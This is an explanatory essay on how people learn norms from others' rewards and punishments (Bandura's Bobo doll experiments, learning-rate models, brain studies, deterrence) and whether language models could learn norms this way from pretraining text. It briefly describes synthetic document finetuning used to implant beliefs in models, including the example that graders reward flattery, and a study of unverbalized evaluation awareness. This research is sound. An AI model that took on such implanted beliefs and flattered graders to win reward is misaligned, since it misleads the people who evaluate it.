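# Learning norms from stories and other people's rewards and punishments, in humans and language models

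## What is vicarious reinforcement, and what is the argument about language models?

A child in nursery school watches the teacher scold a classmate for taking another child's toy. The watching child wants the toy too, but leaves it alone. Psychologists call this vicarious punishment, because the child holds back after seeing someone else punished, without having been punished directly. In vicarious reinforcement, seeing another person rewarded makes an observer more likely to do the same thing. People learn many of their group's rules in these two ways, from stories, news and gossip as well as from what they see firsthand.

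A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it describing people being scolded, promoted, given medals or sent to prison. The model receives none of these rewards or punishments itself, but it might still learn the rules behind them, as the child did, and come to act on those rules. Child psychology and sociology are as relevant as machine learning to whether this happens and how far such reading could replace rewarding and punishing the model's own behaviour.

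### Norms and sanctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its various members in different situations. Examples include the rule against theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation. A newcomer has to work out what the norms are, who each one applies to and when, and what happens when someone breaks it.

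The consequence is usually a sanction, meaning a reward or punishment that others attach to an act. Sanctions can be material, such as a bonus or a fine, or symbolic, such as a word of approval. In the encyclopedia article *Norms*, Benard uses sanctions to distinguish norms from values, which are enforced only by inner feelings such as pride and shame. Benard also distinguishes norms from laws, which a central authority makes and enforces. The word "sanction" covers the enforcement of both norms and laws, from a frown to a prison term, and a story can depict either kind.

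A sanction affects people other than its target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The remark changes the friend's idea of what a prime minister may do, and perhaps the friend's vote, though it doesn't punish the prime minister, who never hears it.

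A direct sanction is a reward or punishment that learners receive for their own acts. Observational learning is the broad category of learning from what others do, and it need not involve sanctions. For example, a child can learn to tie a shoelace by copying an adult. In vicarious reinforcement and vicarious punishment, the observer is influenced by the consequences to the other person. In *Social Learning Theory*, the psychologist Bandura (1971) used "vicarious reinforcement" for any change in observers' behavior that comes from seeing the consequences of others' acts, and called an increase "vicarious positive reinforcement". Teaching texts such as *Observational Learning Modeling* (2022) use "vicarious reinforcement" only for an increase and "vicarious punishment" for a decrease. Their example is a four-year-old who sees her older sister get a time-out for playing in their mother's make-up,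 and who is then tempted to play in it herself. The narrower usage is more convenient because it distinguishes increases from decreases.

### Information, evaluation and tendency

Bandura stressed that the term "vicarious reinforcement" only describes a change in observers and does not explain how it happens. He listed several possible explanations: observers may learn which acts meet with approval, come to expect the same reward for themselves, start to feel the emotions of the person they are watching, or think better or worse of that person or of whoever gives the reward or punishment.

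For a comparison between people and language models it helps to sort the results of watching a sanction into three.

- **Information** is knowledge of what follows an act. The child in the nursery now knows that this teacher scolds children who take toys. Such knowledge is tied to a setting, since behaviour that passes in a nightclub, to use Bandura's example, may bring censure in a church.
- **Evaluation** is the observer's judgement of the act. The child may come to think that taking toys is mean, or wrong, or simply not done.
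- **Tendency** is how likely the observer is to do it. The child leaves the toy alone.

In the nursery, all three may change together, but they don't have to. A child who has only learned that the teacher scolds may leave the toy alone while the teacher is in the room and take it afterwards, without feeling that this is wrong. A burglar who reads about another burglar's five-year sentence learns what the penalty can be, and may respond by trying harder not to get caught.

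Punishing people usually lowers their standing with observers, but Bandura notes that those who risk punishment for their rights and beliefs often gain admiration, which is why authorities are wary of creating martyrs. He adds that observers who think a punishment unjust may become readier to break the rule themselves. As in the nursery, these observers learn that the act brings punishment, but their evaluation and their tendency to act move in the opposite direction. So a learner who can say what happens to offenders has not necessarily adopted the norm. This caution applies to children, and it will matter more with language models because they are very good at saying what happens next.

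### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The plain account that accompanies the *persona selection model*, a theory from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this as the phase in which an AI learns to predict what comes next. A training program takes a passage from a large corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure never marks the conduct in a passage as good or bad, so the model learns to predict a thief's boast in the same way as a thief's remorse.

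Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. For example, it continues the opening of a court report with more of the report, and a bully's side of a quarrel with more bullying.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The grader's score is the closest thing to a direct sanction in a model's training, because it responds to what the model itself did. But Leibo and colleagues point out that the reward in reinforcement learning is a quantity supplied from outside, whereas a social sanction is a symbol, and people have to learn from their surroundings that a given gesture or phrase means disapproval.

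The Assistant is the character whose replies the finished model produces in conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines this one. If they are right, the people and machines in the pretraining text, including those rewarded or punished there, have a good deal of influence on the Assistant.

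To find out what a particular kind of text does to a model, researchers would ideally pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in that respect. Because this is expensive, many use synthetic document finetuning instead. They have one model write many documents that look like ordinary pretraining text and take a chosen claim for granted, then train another model on them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers generated 75 types of document for each fact they wanted to implant, such as a blog post or an academic paper, then 40 ideas for each type and between one and ten documents for each idea, or between 3,000 and 30,000 documents per fact. They then trained the model to predict the next piece of text in these documents, exactly as in pretraining. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the documents include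 news articles, textbook passages and scripts, all written as though the fact were true.

Unlike training on example conversations, this method uses documents that need not show the model how to reply to anyone, so any change in its behaviour has to come from what it read. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the beliefs that earlier studies implanted into three groups: facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (including its training and its graders), and claims about how AI systems behave. Any of these can involve rewards or punishments. For example, a document might report that a bank dismissed a clerk for theft, or that graders give high marks for flattery.

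### The argument for substitution

The case for thinking that reading about sanctions could do the work of receiving them has five premises.

1. People learn norms from the rewards and punishments of others.
2. Stories and reports can carry these rewards and punishments to a learner, as direct observation does.
3. Text contains a great many of them.
4. A model has to learn them in order to predict text well.
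5. What the model learns in this way governs how it acts itself.

If all five premises hold, a model can learn norms from sanctions it never received, and well-chosen text could replace some of the work of graders. How much it could replace is an open question, since reading might replace direct sanctions for some norms and only reduce the number needed for others. The conclusion about models depends on the last three premises. The two about people make it plausible by showing that at least one kind of learner can learn this way, and they suggest what to look for. Results from child psychology can therefore strengthen or weaken the analogy, but they can't establish or refute the conclusion about models.

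Experiments can test whether people learn norms from others' sanctions (premise 1). Some participants see a person rewarded or punished for an act, others see the same act without consequences, and then everyone gets the chance to do it. The encyclopedia article *Observational Learning* makes the strong claim that watching others can teach people nearly everything they learn by direct experience. It extends the claim to symbolic media, which is premise 2. To test premise 2, the experimenter replaces the live scene with a tale, a film or a rumour. A listener who can repeat the moral of a story has acquired information and perhaps an evaluation, but only a test of conduct can show whether they have acquired a tendency to act on it.

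Testing the claim about what text contains (premise 3) requires reading texts and counting how often writers show an act together with its sanction, and how often they leave one of the two out. Omission is a difficulty. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Norms from Stories* that stories seldom spell out their norms, because writers assume that readers already know them. Children's stories are an exception, so the researchers used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained classifiers to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. This tested whether norms can be recovered from stories, but not whether sanctions convey them, because the labels depended on which character was acting, not on what happened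 to him afterwards. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) comes closer to the question of sanctions with the example of a mother who shakes her head just after her child yells in a store. An artificial agent could treat such a pairing of behaviour and response as evidence of a norm, and the paper proposes stories as a further source.

Analysis of the training objective can address part of premise 4, but the rest depends on what trained models actually predict. The premise is also ambiguous. A model predicting the next line of a story in which a clerk robs the till clearly benefits from information about what employers do to thieving clerks, and it may need to represent how the other characters judge the theft. The claim that it must share their judgement is much stronger. Premise 5 goes further and requires a change in what the model would do if someone put it in charge of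 the till.

The evidence for premise 5 therefore has to come from experiments that change the text, hold the rest of the training fixed, and measure the model's conduct as well as its opinions. Anthropic has run such experiments, training Claude on machine-written stories about AIs that behave admirably. However, a story like this can work simply as an example, even if it contains no reward. To isolate vicarious reinforcement, an experimenter would have to keep the act the same and vary only its consequences for the character.

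Leibo and colleagues offer the most developed theory of how prediction could turn into action, though it is a theory of people. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain. The person acts by using it to answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and doing what it predicts. The theory also defines sensitivity to sanctions in terms of p(a), the probability that someone does a in a given context. A person is sensitive to a sanction if p(a) falls when their memory gains an episode in which a stranger did a and somebody disapproved. The theory does not use a scalar reward.

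Two obstacles stand in the way of applying this account to a language model, even though it makes the step from premise 4 to premise 5 look short. The first is that a remembered episode influences a person by being part of the context when they act, which for a language model corresponds to text in the prompt. The argument for substitution is about episodes that the model met in training and that are no longer in its context, and Leibo and colleagues leave the question of how best to train such memories into the weights to future experiments. The second obstacle is the phrase "a person such as I". An adult answers that question with a settled identity, whereas a base model can continue the text as the thief, the employer or the judge, and the same story about a robbed till implies different actions for each role.

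## What did Bandura's experiments show?

Much of the evidence that people learn norms from other people's rewards and punishments comes from experiments that Albert Bandura and his colleagues ran with nursery-school children in the early 1960s. In the best known, a child watches an adult attack an inflatable toy clown called a Bobo doll, and the experimenters then observe what the child does with a similar doll. Psychologists call the adult the "model", but "performer" avoids confusion with language models.

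### Copying without any sanction

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested whether children would copy an adult who was no longer in the room. They recruited 36 boys and 36 girls from the Stanford University Nursery School, with an average age of a little over four. The experimenter and a teacher rated how aggressive the children already were, and the researchers used the ratings to form three matched groups of 24. One group saw an aggressive adult, another saw a calm adult, and the control group saw neither.

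In the first two groups, each child sat in a corner making pictures with potato prints while a man or a woman played in the opposite corner. The calm adult assembled construction toys for ten minutes. The aggressive adult turned after about a minute to a five-foot Bobo doll, sat on it, punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The researchers chose acts that children were unlikely to invent, so a child who performed them had almost certainly learned them from the adult.

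The experimenter then took each child to another part of the nursery and offered very attractive toys. After about two minutes she took them back, saying she was keeping them for other children. She did this with all 72 children so that they would be mildly annoyed. In the next room the child found a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and dart guns, along with crayons, a tea set and other peaceful toys. For 20 minutes, observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the child did in every five-second interval.

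All but two of the children who had seen the aggressive adult performed some of the unusual acts, while about 70% of the other children performed none. Boys who had watched the aggressive man averaged 25.8 imitative physical attacks, compared with 2.0 for boys in the control group. The averages for girls were 7.2 and 1.2. About a third of the children in the aggressive condition also repeated the adult's harmless comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella", but no child in the other groups did.

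Nobody rewarded or punished the adult, so this was observational learning without vicarious reinforcement. Bandura and colleagues thought that the children might have inferred from seeing an adult hit the doll that hitting was allowed. But permission alone would not explain why they used the adult's own moves and phrases. The children also already had norms of their own. Some boys objected to the woman's behaviour ("That's not the way for a lady to behave"), while both boys and girls praised the man as a good fighter.

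Children can also learn aggression from a performer on a screen. In *Learning through modeling* (1973), Bandura describes a follow-up in which some children watched a live adult, some watched the same adult on film, and others watched an adult dressed as a cartoon cat on a television screen. The filmed adult taught the distinctive attacks as well as the live one did. Children were less inclined to copy the cat, but it raised their overall aggression just as much. Bandura also claims that people can learn equally well from a demonstration, a picture or a verbal description, if all three carry the same information, hold attention equally well and suit the learner's abilities. These conditions are hard to meet, since a written account of a fight usually leaves out much that a film would show.

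### Adding a reward or a punishment

In *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning* (1963), Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross varied the consequences of the performer's aggression. They assigned 40 boys and 40 girls from the same nursery school to four groups. One group watched a five-minute television programme in which a man used force and abuse to defeat another man in a playroom. A second group saw the same aggression end in severe punishment. A third saw the two men play energetically with the same toys but without aggression, and the fourth saw no programme. Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom with the doll and other objects from the programme, while raters counted the imitative acts without knowing which version the child had seen.

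Children who had seen the aggressor win copied him more than children who had seen him punished, although many children, especially girls, copied very little. Afterwards the researchers asked the children what they thought of the two men and which one they would rather be like. Children chose the aggressor more often when he had won than when he had been punished, even though those who chose the winner often described him as mean. His success made them want to be like him without making them approve of what he did. In the terms of the nursery example, their tendency to copy him did not match their evaluation of him, so a researcher who asked only whether he had behaved well would have wrongly predicted whom they would copy.

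However, the experiment did not show whether the children who left the doll alone after seeing the punishment remembered the attacks and held back, or had never learned them properly. The researchers recommended further work to separate learning from performance, and Bandura took this up in his next study.

### The 1965 study

Bandura showed a film to 33 boys and 33 girls in three groups, with a different ending for each group. In every version, a man makes a series of unusual physical and verbal attacks on a Bobo doll. In one ending, another adult praises him lavishly and gives him treats. In another, the adult punishes him severely. In the third, the attacks have no consequences. Bandura gives his own account of the experiment in *Principles of Behavior Modification* (1969).

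After the film, each child was left alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys, without instructions. Observers counted how many different acts from the film the child copied. Children who had seen the man rewarded, or had seen no consequences, copied significantly more of the acts than children who had seen him punished. Boys copied more acts than girls did, and the gap was widest among children who had seen him punished.

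The experimenter then offered every child a reward for showing what the man had done. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university teaching text, says the children earned stickers and juice for each act they reproduced. The differences between the three groups disappeared, and the difference between boys and girls almost disappeared. Photographs in a Macmillan textbook show a girl who did not copy the adult's attacks on the doll at first but did once she could earn a reward.

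The offer came after the film, so it could not have taught the children any of the acts. Those who had seen the punishment must already have known how to perform them. Psychologists distinguish acquisition, which is learning how to do something, from performance, which is doing it, and the two tests measured these separately. Seeing the man punished reduced performance but not acquisition. Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others* compares the result with latent learning, which the psychologist Edward Tolman studied in rats. A rat that explores a maze without finding food can learn the layout, but it shows this only when there is food to run for.

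Each group in the study had about 22 children, so Bandura could have missed a small difference between groups in how much they learned. Offering stickers also showed the children that an adult now wanted them to hit the doll, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of this permission. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main conclusion, because children can't reproduce unusual acts on request unless they have learned them.

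A more important limit is that only observed punishment had a clear effect in the unprompted test. Children who had seen the man rewarded imitated him about as much as children who had seen no consequences. Bandura later reported the same pattern in other experiments on behaviour that adults normally disapprove of. His explanation was that children expect such behaviour to be punished, so they take the absence of punishment as permission. The 1965 study is therefore good evidence for vicarious punishment but much weaker evidence for vicarious reinforcement, in the narrow sense that seeing a reward increases imitation.

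The girls had learned nearly as much as the boys but performed less of it. This gave psychologists another way to interpret girls' low scores in such studies, which researchers had usually taken as a sign that girls did not identify with a masculine role. A possible reason the girls held back, which Bandura and colleagues had suggested in the 1961 paper, is that parents reward children for copying what suits their sex and discourage them from copying what doesn't. If so, direct sanctions at home were already limiting how much girls imitated what they had learned by watching.

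Bandura's results suggest that punishing a character at the end of a story does not stop readers from learning how to do what the character did. A story in which a burglar goes to prison may teach burglary just as well as one in which he escapes, and readers may disregard the warning once someone offers them a good enough reason. The same could be true of a language model trained on such stories.

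### From watching to doing

Bandura divided the path from watching to doing into attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. If any of these fails, the observer won't copy the act.

The behavior people pay attention to depends partly on whom they spend time with. A member of a delinquent gang has many more chances to observe aggression than a child who grows up among Quakers. People also pay more attention to others who are attractive or whose methods seem to work.

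Retention means storing what one has seen, as images or in words. Words are often more efficient. A route, for example, is easier to remember as "right, left, right, right, left" than as a picture of every corner. *Principles of Behavior Modification* describes a 1966 experiment in which children watched a filmed performer. Some put the performer's acts into words as they watched, others only watched, and others had to count rapidly, which kept them from describing the acts to themselves. Afterwards, the children who had used words reproduced the most acts and those who had counted reproduced the fewest.

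Reproduction is turning the memory into movement. In Bandura's example, a young child may have learned how to drive a car by watching but still be too short to operate the controls. Motivation determines whether people use what they have learned. The 1965 study isolates motivation, because the stickers could not affect what the children had noticed in the film, what they remembered of it or what they were physically able to do.

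Rewards can also affect learning, because people who expect to gain from an act watch it more closely and rehearse it more. Bandura thought this mattered most when observers could choose what to watch. Children who watched television in a darkened room with nothing to distract them learned just as much whether or not the experimenters had promised a reward for correct imitation.

The consequences for the performer mostly affect the observer's motivation to copy the act. One of the explanations Bandura listed is that they provide information about which acts meet with approval. Rosekrans and Hartup (1967) found that children who always saw aggression rewarded were the most aggressive afterwards, and those who always saw it punished copied almost none of it. Children who saw it sometimes rewarded and sometimes punished fell in between. This matters for any large collection of stories, because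 an act such as theft will be punished in some of them and rewarded in others.

Observed rewards can also motivate people by changing what they expect for themselves. In an experiment by Bruning (1965), children saw a performer receive large or small rewards and then did the same task for rewards of their own. They worked faster if they had seen larger rewards than they received, and more slowly if they had seen smaller ones. The children could learn nothing new about how to do the task from the size of the observed reward, so it must have affected their speed by changing their expectations. Bruning attributed the difference to frustration in the first group and satisfaction in the second.

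Emotion is a third way of learning from others' experiences. In experiments by Berger (1962), people heard a tone and then saw someone pretend to suffer a painful electric shock. After several repetitions they reacted emotionally to the tone alone, although nobody had shocked them. Crooks (1967) found something similar in monkeys. They heard recorded cries of distress whenever another monkey touched an object, and afterwards they avoided that object. They played freely with a second object that Crooks had paired with the same cries played backwards.

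Finally, consequences can change the performer's standing, as they did for the victorious aggressor in the 1963 study. The performer's own reaction also matters. Porro (1968) showed children a film of a girl or woman who broke a rule about toys and either approved of what she had done or criticised herself for it. Of the children who saw her approve, 80% went on to handle toys that the experimenter had forbidden, compared with 20% of those who saw her criticise herself. Nobody else in this experiment delivered the sanction, which suggests that a character's remorse may have some of the same effect on viewers as a punishment.

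Only some of these routes have an obvious counterpart in a language model. A model can certainly learn which acts people approve of. It is much more doubtful that it could expect a reward for itself, or feel anything when reading about someone else's pain.

### Is imitation itself a rewarded habit?

Some psychologists thought that Bandura had underestimated direct reinforcement. In *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), Miller and Dollard had already argued that people learn to imitate as they learn other habits, by trying it and being rewarded. In their experiments, a leader chose one of two boxes, and the observer received a reward for choosing the same one. Observers soon learned to follow the leader, and later followed new leaders in new situations.

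Bandura replied that the leader had only shown the observers where to go. They already knew how to walk to a box, and a light above the correct one would have worked as well. The theory also requires people to perform an act before they can learn it. *Principles of Behavior Modification* gives the example of a talking mynah bird, which on this theory could learn the word "reinforcement" only if it first said the word by accident and someone rewarded it.

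Baer and Sherman (1964) had a more sophisticated version. A puppet praised young children for copying three of its acts, including nodding its head. It also pressed a bar, but never praised them for copying that. Some children copied the bar-pressing too. On this view, after enough rewards for copying, similarity to another person becomes rewarding in itself, so people go on to imitate acts that nobody has rewarded them for. This could explain the doll studies, since any four-year-old has often been praised for copying adults.

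Bandura pointed out that the results were uneven. The praise had no effect on imitation in a third of the children, and about half of the others with data hardly copied the unrewarded act. In a later study by Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967), three children with severe intellectual disabilities learned to imitate for food and approval. When the experimenters gave the same rewards at set times instead of for copying, imitation quickly collapsed. Bandura argued that the children would have kept imitating for longer if similarity had become rewarding in itself. He thought the children copied the unrewarded acts because they couldn't easily tell those acts from the rewarded ones. He cited Berkowitz (1968) in support, who found that children given food only at the end of a session imitated much more when they could see the food.

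Gewirtz and Stingle (1968) compared imitation to a task in which a person picks out the item that matches a sample. Bandura answered that someone might match recordings of operatic arias perfectly and still be unable to sing a note. In the standard reinforcement account, a cue leads to a response, and the response leads to a reward. Bandura's most general objection was that people often watch an act without responding or being rewarded, then perform it weeks later when the performer is gone. Since there was no response or reward when they learned the act, they must have learned it through what they stored in memory.

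This is convincing for particular acts, since nobody had rewarded the children in the doll studies for sitting on a Bobo doll and punching its nose. It does not settle where the general readiness to imitate comes from. In the 1961 paper, Bandura and colleagues assumed that earlier rewards had given the children habits of imitation, citing Miller and Dollard. Bandura later wrote that the best test would use animals whose whole history of rewards the experimenter controls. He mentioned preliminary work by Foss (1964), in which mynah birds copied unusual whistles from a tape recorder without any earlier reward for copying. The argument for substitution does not depend on the answer, because it only needs learners to pick up new acts and norms without a separate reward for each.

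### Objections to the doll studies

A Bobo doll is a toy made to be hit. It bounces back up, and hitting it harms no one, so critics doubt that the children were showing aggression. The 1961 results partly support them. Ordinary punching of the doll was about as common in the control group as among children who had seen an adult attack it. Seeing the adult led children to copy distinctive acts and made them somewhat more hostile towards other toys. The studies are therefore better evidence about how children learn new acts than about what makes them violent. The psychologist Guy Cumberbatch also reported in 1990 that children who had never played with a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the attack as children who had.

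Another objection is that the children guessed what the experimenters wanted. Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose to participants, and so influence their behaviour, "demand characteristics". *The Game Within the Game* (2024), a paper about research on violent video games, reports that the size of their effects varies greatly between studies, so we can't assume that they were large or small here. A child who sees an adult attack a doll and then finds a similar doll in the next room may well conclude that hitting it is the game. This would explain much of the copying in 1961. The objection is weaker against the 1965 comparison, because all the children saw the same attack and only the ending differed. If a child left the doll alone because the punishment suggested that adults there disliked the behaviour, the child would have learned a norm from someone else's punishment.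 But that norm might apply only to the laboratory, and the child might forget it soon after leaving.

One weakness of the 1961 scoring was that the man who played the male performer also scored all 72 children, and those who had seen an aggressive adult were easy to recognise from their behaviour. However, a second observer independently scored half the sessions, and their scores agreed closely, probably because both were counting specific acts such as a blow with a mallet.

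It is harder to answer the objection that the children were tested within minutes of watching. These experiments can't establish that the effect of an observed punishment lasts for weeks, let alone that it shapes a person's character. All three studies also used children of about the same age from one university nursery school, and in 1961 some comparisons between boys and girls involved groups of only six. The performers had no close relationship with the children, unlike the parents, teachers and friends whose rewards and punishments matter most in ordinary life.

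Other critics accept that the children imitated but dispute the reason. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, offer a psychoanalytic explanation based on unconscious processes. An older idea of this kind is "identification with the aggressor", in which a frightened child takes on the qualities of the person who threatens them. Bandura and colleagues argued against it in 1961, because the adults in their study were fairly neutral figures who never threatened the children, and in an earlier experiment children had copied aggression equally from a warm adult and a distant one. They proposed comparing performers whom children feared, liked or felt neutral about, to find out whether watching alone was enough to make children imitate.

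## Can watching a sanction replace receiving one?

Later experiments also found effects of vicarious punishment outside Bandura's nursery school. *Effects of Vicarious Punishment* (Malouff, Thorsteinsson and colleagues, 2009) combined 21 samples with a total of 876 participants. People who had watched someone be punished for an act did it less than control groups did, by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The effect appeared in both adults and children, with both filmed and live performers, and with both mild and severe punishments.

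These results show that watching a sanction has an effect. They don't show that the effect is as large as that of receiving one, because observers were compared with a control group and not with people who were punished themselves.

### How an observed outcome changes a value

Much of the newer research uses a simple rule from the theory of reinforcement learning. A person attaches a value, V, to each act, which is roughly how good or bad they expect the outcome to be. When they see the actual outcome, the value moves part of the way towards it:

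new V = old V + α × (outcome − old V)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, give the example of someone who expects chocolate ice cream to be worth 0.6 and finds that it is worth 1, so the prediction error is 0.4. If α is 0, the person still expects 0.6 next time, and if α is 1, they expect 1, based only on the latest ice cream.

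The formula can also use another person's outcome, which an observer can give less weight by using a smaller α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child in the nursery values taking a toy at +2 because toys are fun, that a scolding makes the outcome −8, and that α is 0.5 for her own outcomes and 0.1 for other children's. If the teacher scolds her, the value falls to 2 + 0.5 × (−8 − 2) = −3, and she will probably leave toys alone. If she sees the teacher scold a classmate, it falls only to 2 + 0.1 × (−8 − 2) = +1, so the toy still tempts her. The value drops below zero after she sees a third scolding, and after seven it is slightly lower than after one scolding of her own.

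On these assumptions, watching and direct punishment both move the value towards −8, but watching does so more slowly. If the child instead believes that taking a toy would still be worth +1 to her because the teacher would only scold her mildly, she will put +1 in the formula instead of −8, and no number of observed scoldings will bring the value below +1. More examples can make up for a low learning rate, but not for the belief that she would be treated more gently. Since text can supply a reader with any number of examples, such a belief is a more serious problem than a low learning rate for the argument that watching a sanction can replace receiving one.

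### Observed outcomes in the brain

Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, tested whether people learn this way. They scanned the brains of 21 adults who repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures to win points or avoid losing them, and later exchanged the points for money. One picture gave a good result 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before each choice, participants watched another player face the same two pictures, although a computer made that player's choices. Sometimes they saw both the choice and its outcome, sometimes only the choice, and sometimes neither.

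Participants picked the better picture most often when they saw both the other player's choice and its outcome, and least often when they saw neither. They copied the other player on 66% of trials when they saw only the choice, but on 41% when they also saw the outcome. Copying alone can't explain these results, because people who could see how a choice had turned out relied on that instead. Burke and colleagues modeled this by updating a picture's value twice in each trial, first with the other player's outcome and then with the participant's own, using a separate learning rate for each.

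The scans suggest that the brain handles people's own outcomes and another player's outcomes differently. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, followed the prediction errors for the other player's outcomes. The ventral striatum, a deeper region that responds when people's own rewards are better than expected, became more active when the other player did worse than expected. Participants may have felt some rivalry, though they had nothing to gain from his losses. Burke and colleagues are cautious about this, partly because they had no comparison trials without another person.

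Studies of patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence than scans, which can only show that brain activity and learning go together. In *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, patients with damage to that region learned from their own rewards about as well as other brain-damaged patients did, but the rewards they saw others receive influenced their choices less. So the same formula may describe both kinds of learning even though they depend on partly different circuits, and someone can be good at one and bad at the other.

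### Learning fear by watching

For learning fear, watching comes close to direct experience. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research on humans and other animals, describes an experiment by Olsson and Phelps (2004) in which people learned to fear certain faces. Some received electric shocks, some watched another person receive them, and some only heard about them. Those who had received or watched the shocks later reacted even when the faces were masked so that they couldn't consciously see them. Those who had only heard about the shocks reacted only to faces they could see. This difference is a problem for premise 2, which treats stories as equivalent to direct observation, though the last group heard only a bare warning, which is much less vivid than a good story.

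An emotional reaction to someone else's pain is not enough for learning. *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* tested 35 pairs of male friends. One friend in each pair watched the other receive shocks after one signal but never after a second. All the observers reacted strongly to their friend's distress, but only those who had worked out which signal came before the shock later reacted to the two signals differently. Similarly, a child who sees a classmate crying but doesn't know what he did may be upset and still learn nothing about the rule he broke.

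### Copying an outcome or inferring a preference

The people in Burke's experiment learned which picture paid better. Learning a norm usually also involves learning what other people want, and it's possible to learn that without seeing anyone rewarded or punished.

In *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), participants received unfair splits of money from another player and at first preferred compensating themselves to punishing him. They then made the same kind of decision for someone else, and learned after each one what that person would have preferred. If the person wanted to punish, participants became more punitive when they next received unfair splits themselves. A version of the simple learning rule described their choices reasonably well. FeldmanHall's laboratory later found that people can be influenced in this way without making decisions for anyone else.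 Brown University's *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* (2019) reports five experiments with almost 400 participants, in which exposure to the preferences of a few others raised the punishments people recommended by 40%.

A harder test is whether people will adopt a norm that costs them money. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues used the ultimatum game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. People often reject offers that give them too little but seldom reject those that give them too much.

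The researchers recruited 200 participants, who first responded to offers of between 10 and 90 cents out of a dollar. Each participant then accepted or rejected offers on behalf of a "teacher" and learned after every decision what the teacher would have done. Half had a teacher who rejected only offers that gave him too little, and the other half had one who also rejected offers that gave him too much. When participants played for themselves again, the second group had become more likely than the first to reject offers in their own favour. Their rejection rate rose relative to the first group's by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 for offers of 90.

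This has two possible explanations. Participants may have learned a separate value for accepting or rejecting each kind of offer, as in the simple rule. Or they may have inferred how much the teacher disliked getting less than the other player and how much he disliked getting more, and predicted his answers from that. Only the second explanation implies that a lesson about a 70-cent offer would carry over to a 90-cent one. In a second experiment, participants received no feedback on the most extreme offers but still applied the teacher's preferences to them. A model based on inferred preferences fitted the choices best in both experiments.

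The journal, eLife, published its reviewers' doubts with the paper and rated the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer objected that every participant had a teacher, so either teacher could have caused the difference between the groups. In the second experiment, the difference seems to have come mostly from the teacher who accepted generous offers. His pupils rejected such offers less often than before, while the other group's rejections did not rise significantly. His pupils may simply have learned that it is all right to keep the money. Zhang and colleagues agree that a group with no teacher, or an indifferent one, would have helped, and point out that people with an indifferent teacher changed little in the 2018 study.

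The same reviewer doubted that participants had to think about the teacher's preferences. Little Albert, a baby whom early behaviourists trained to fear a rat, also became afraid of rabbits, presumably without any theory of animals. A learner who noticed only how much money the teacher got could generalise in the same way. The researchers tested one rule that spreads learning between similar offers, and it fitted the data less well, but other such rules remain possible. Another reviewer argued that this was not vicarious learning, because participants made the decisions themselves and received corrections. The researchers then removed "vicarious" from most of the paper. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can pick up another person's standards, but weak evidence about how they do it.

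Children don't always copy a sanction they see an adult apply. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, which used a pretend world of dolls, children who saw an adult punish the wrong target usually punished the wrongdoer instead. Their existing view of who deserved punishment was stronger than their tendency to imitate.

### Crime and work

Criminologists used to distinguish the effect of legal punishment on the offenders who receive it ("specific deterrence") from its effect on everyone else ("general deterrence"). Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued that one theory should cover both, since the same person can have direct and indirect experience of punishment. They also included experience of avoiding punishment, either personally or through knowing others who have avoided it. In the learning rule, an unpunished offence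 also counts as an outcome, and it raises the value of the act again. If someone has driven home drunk ten times without being caught, those ten experiences weigh against a news report of another driver's conviction.

Researchers have often tested the theory on drink-driving. Piquero and Paternoster did so in *An application of Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence*, and Piquero and Pogarsky (2002), in *Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence*, added impulsivity to the four kinds of experience. Another test, on people's intentions to drink and drive, only partly supported deterrence. But surveys are a poor way to settle the matter, because they rely on people's estimates of how often their friends offend and what happens to them. A person who knows many unpunished drink-drivers may also be following their example, or may have chosen them as friends because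 he drinks and drives too.

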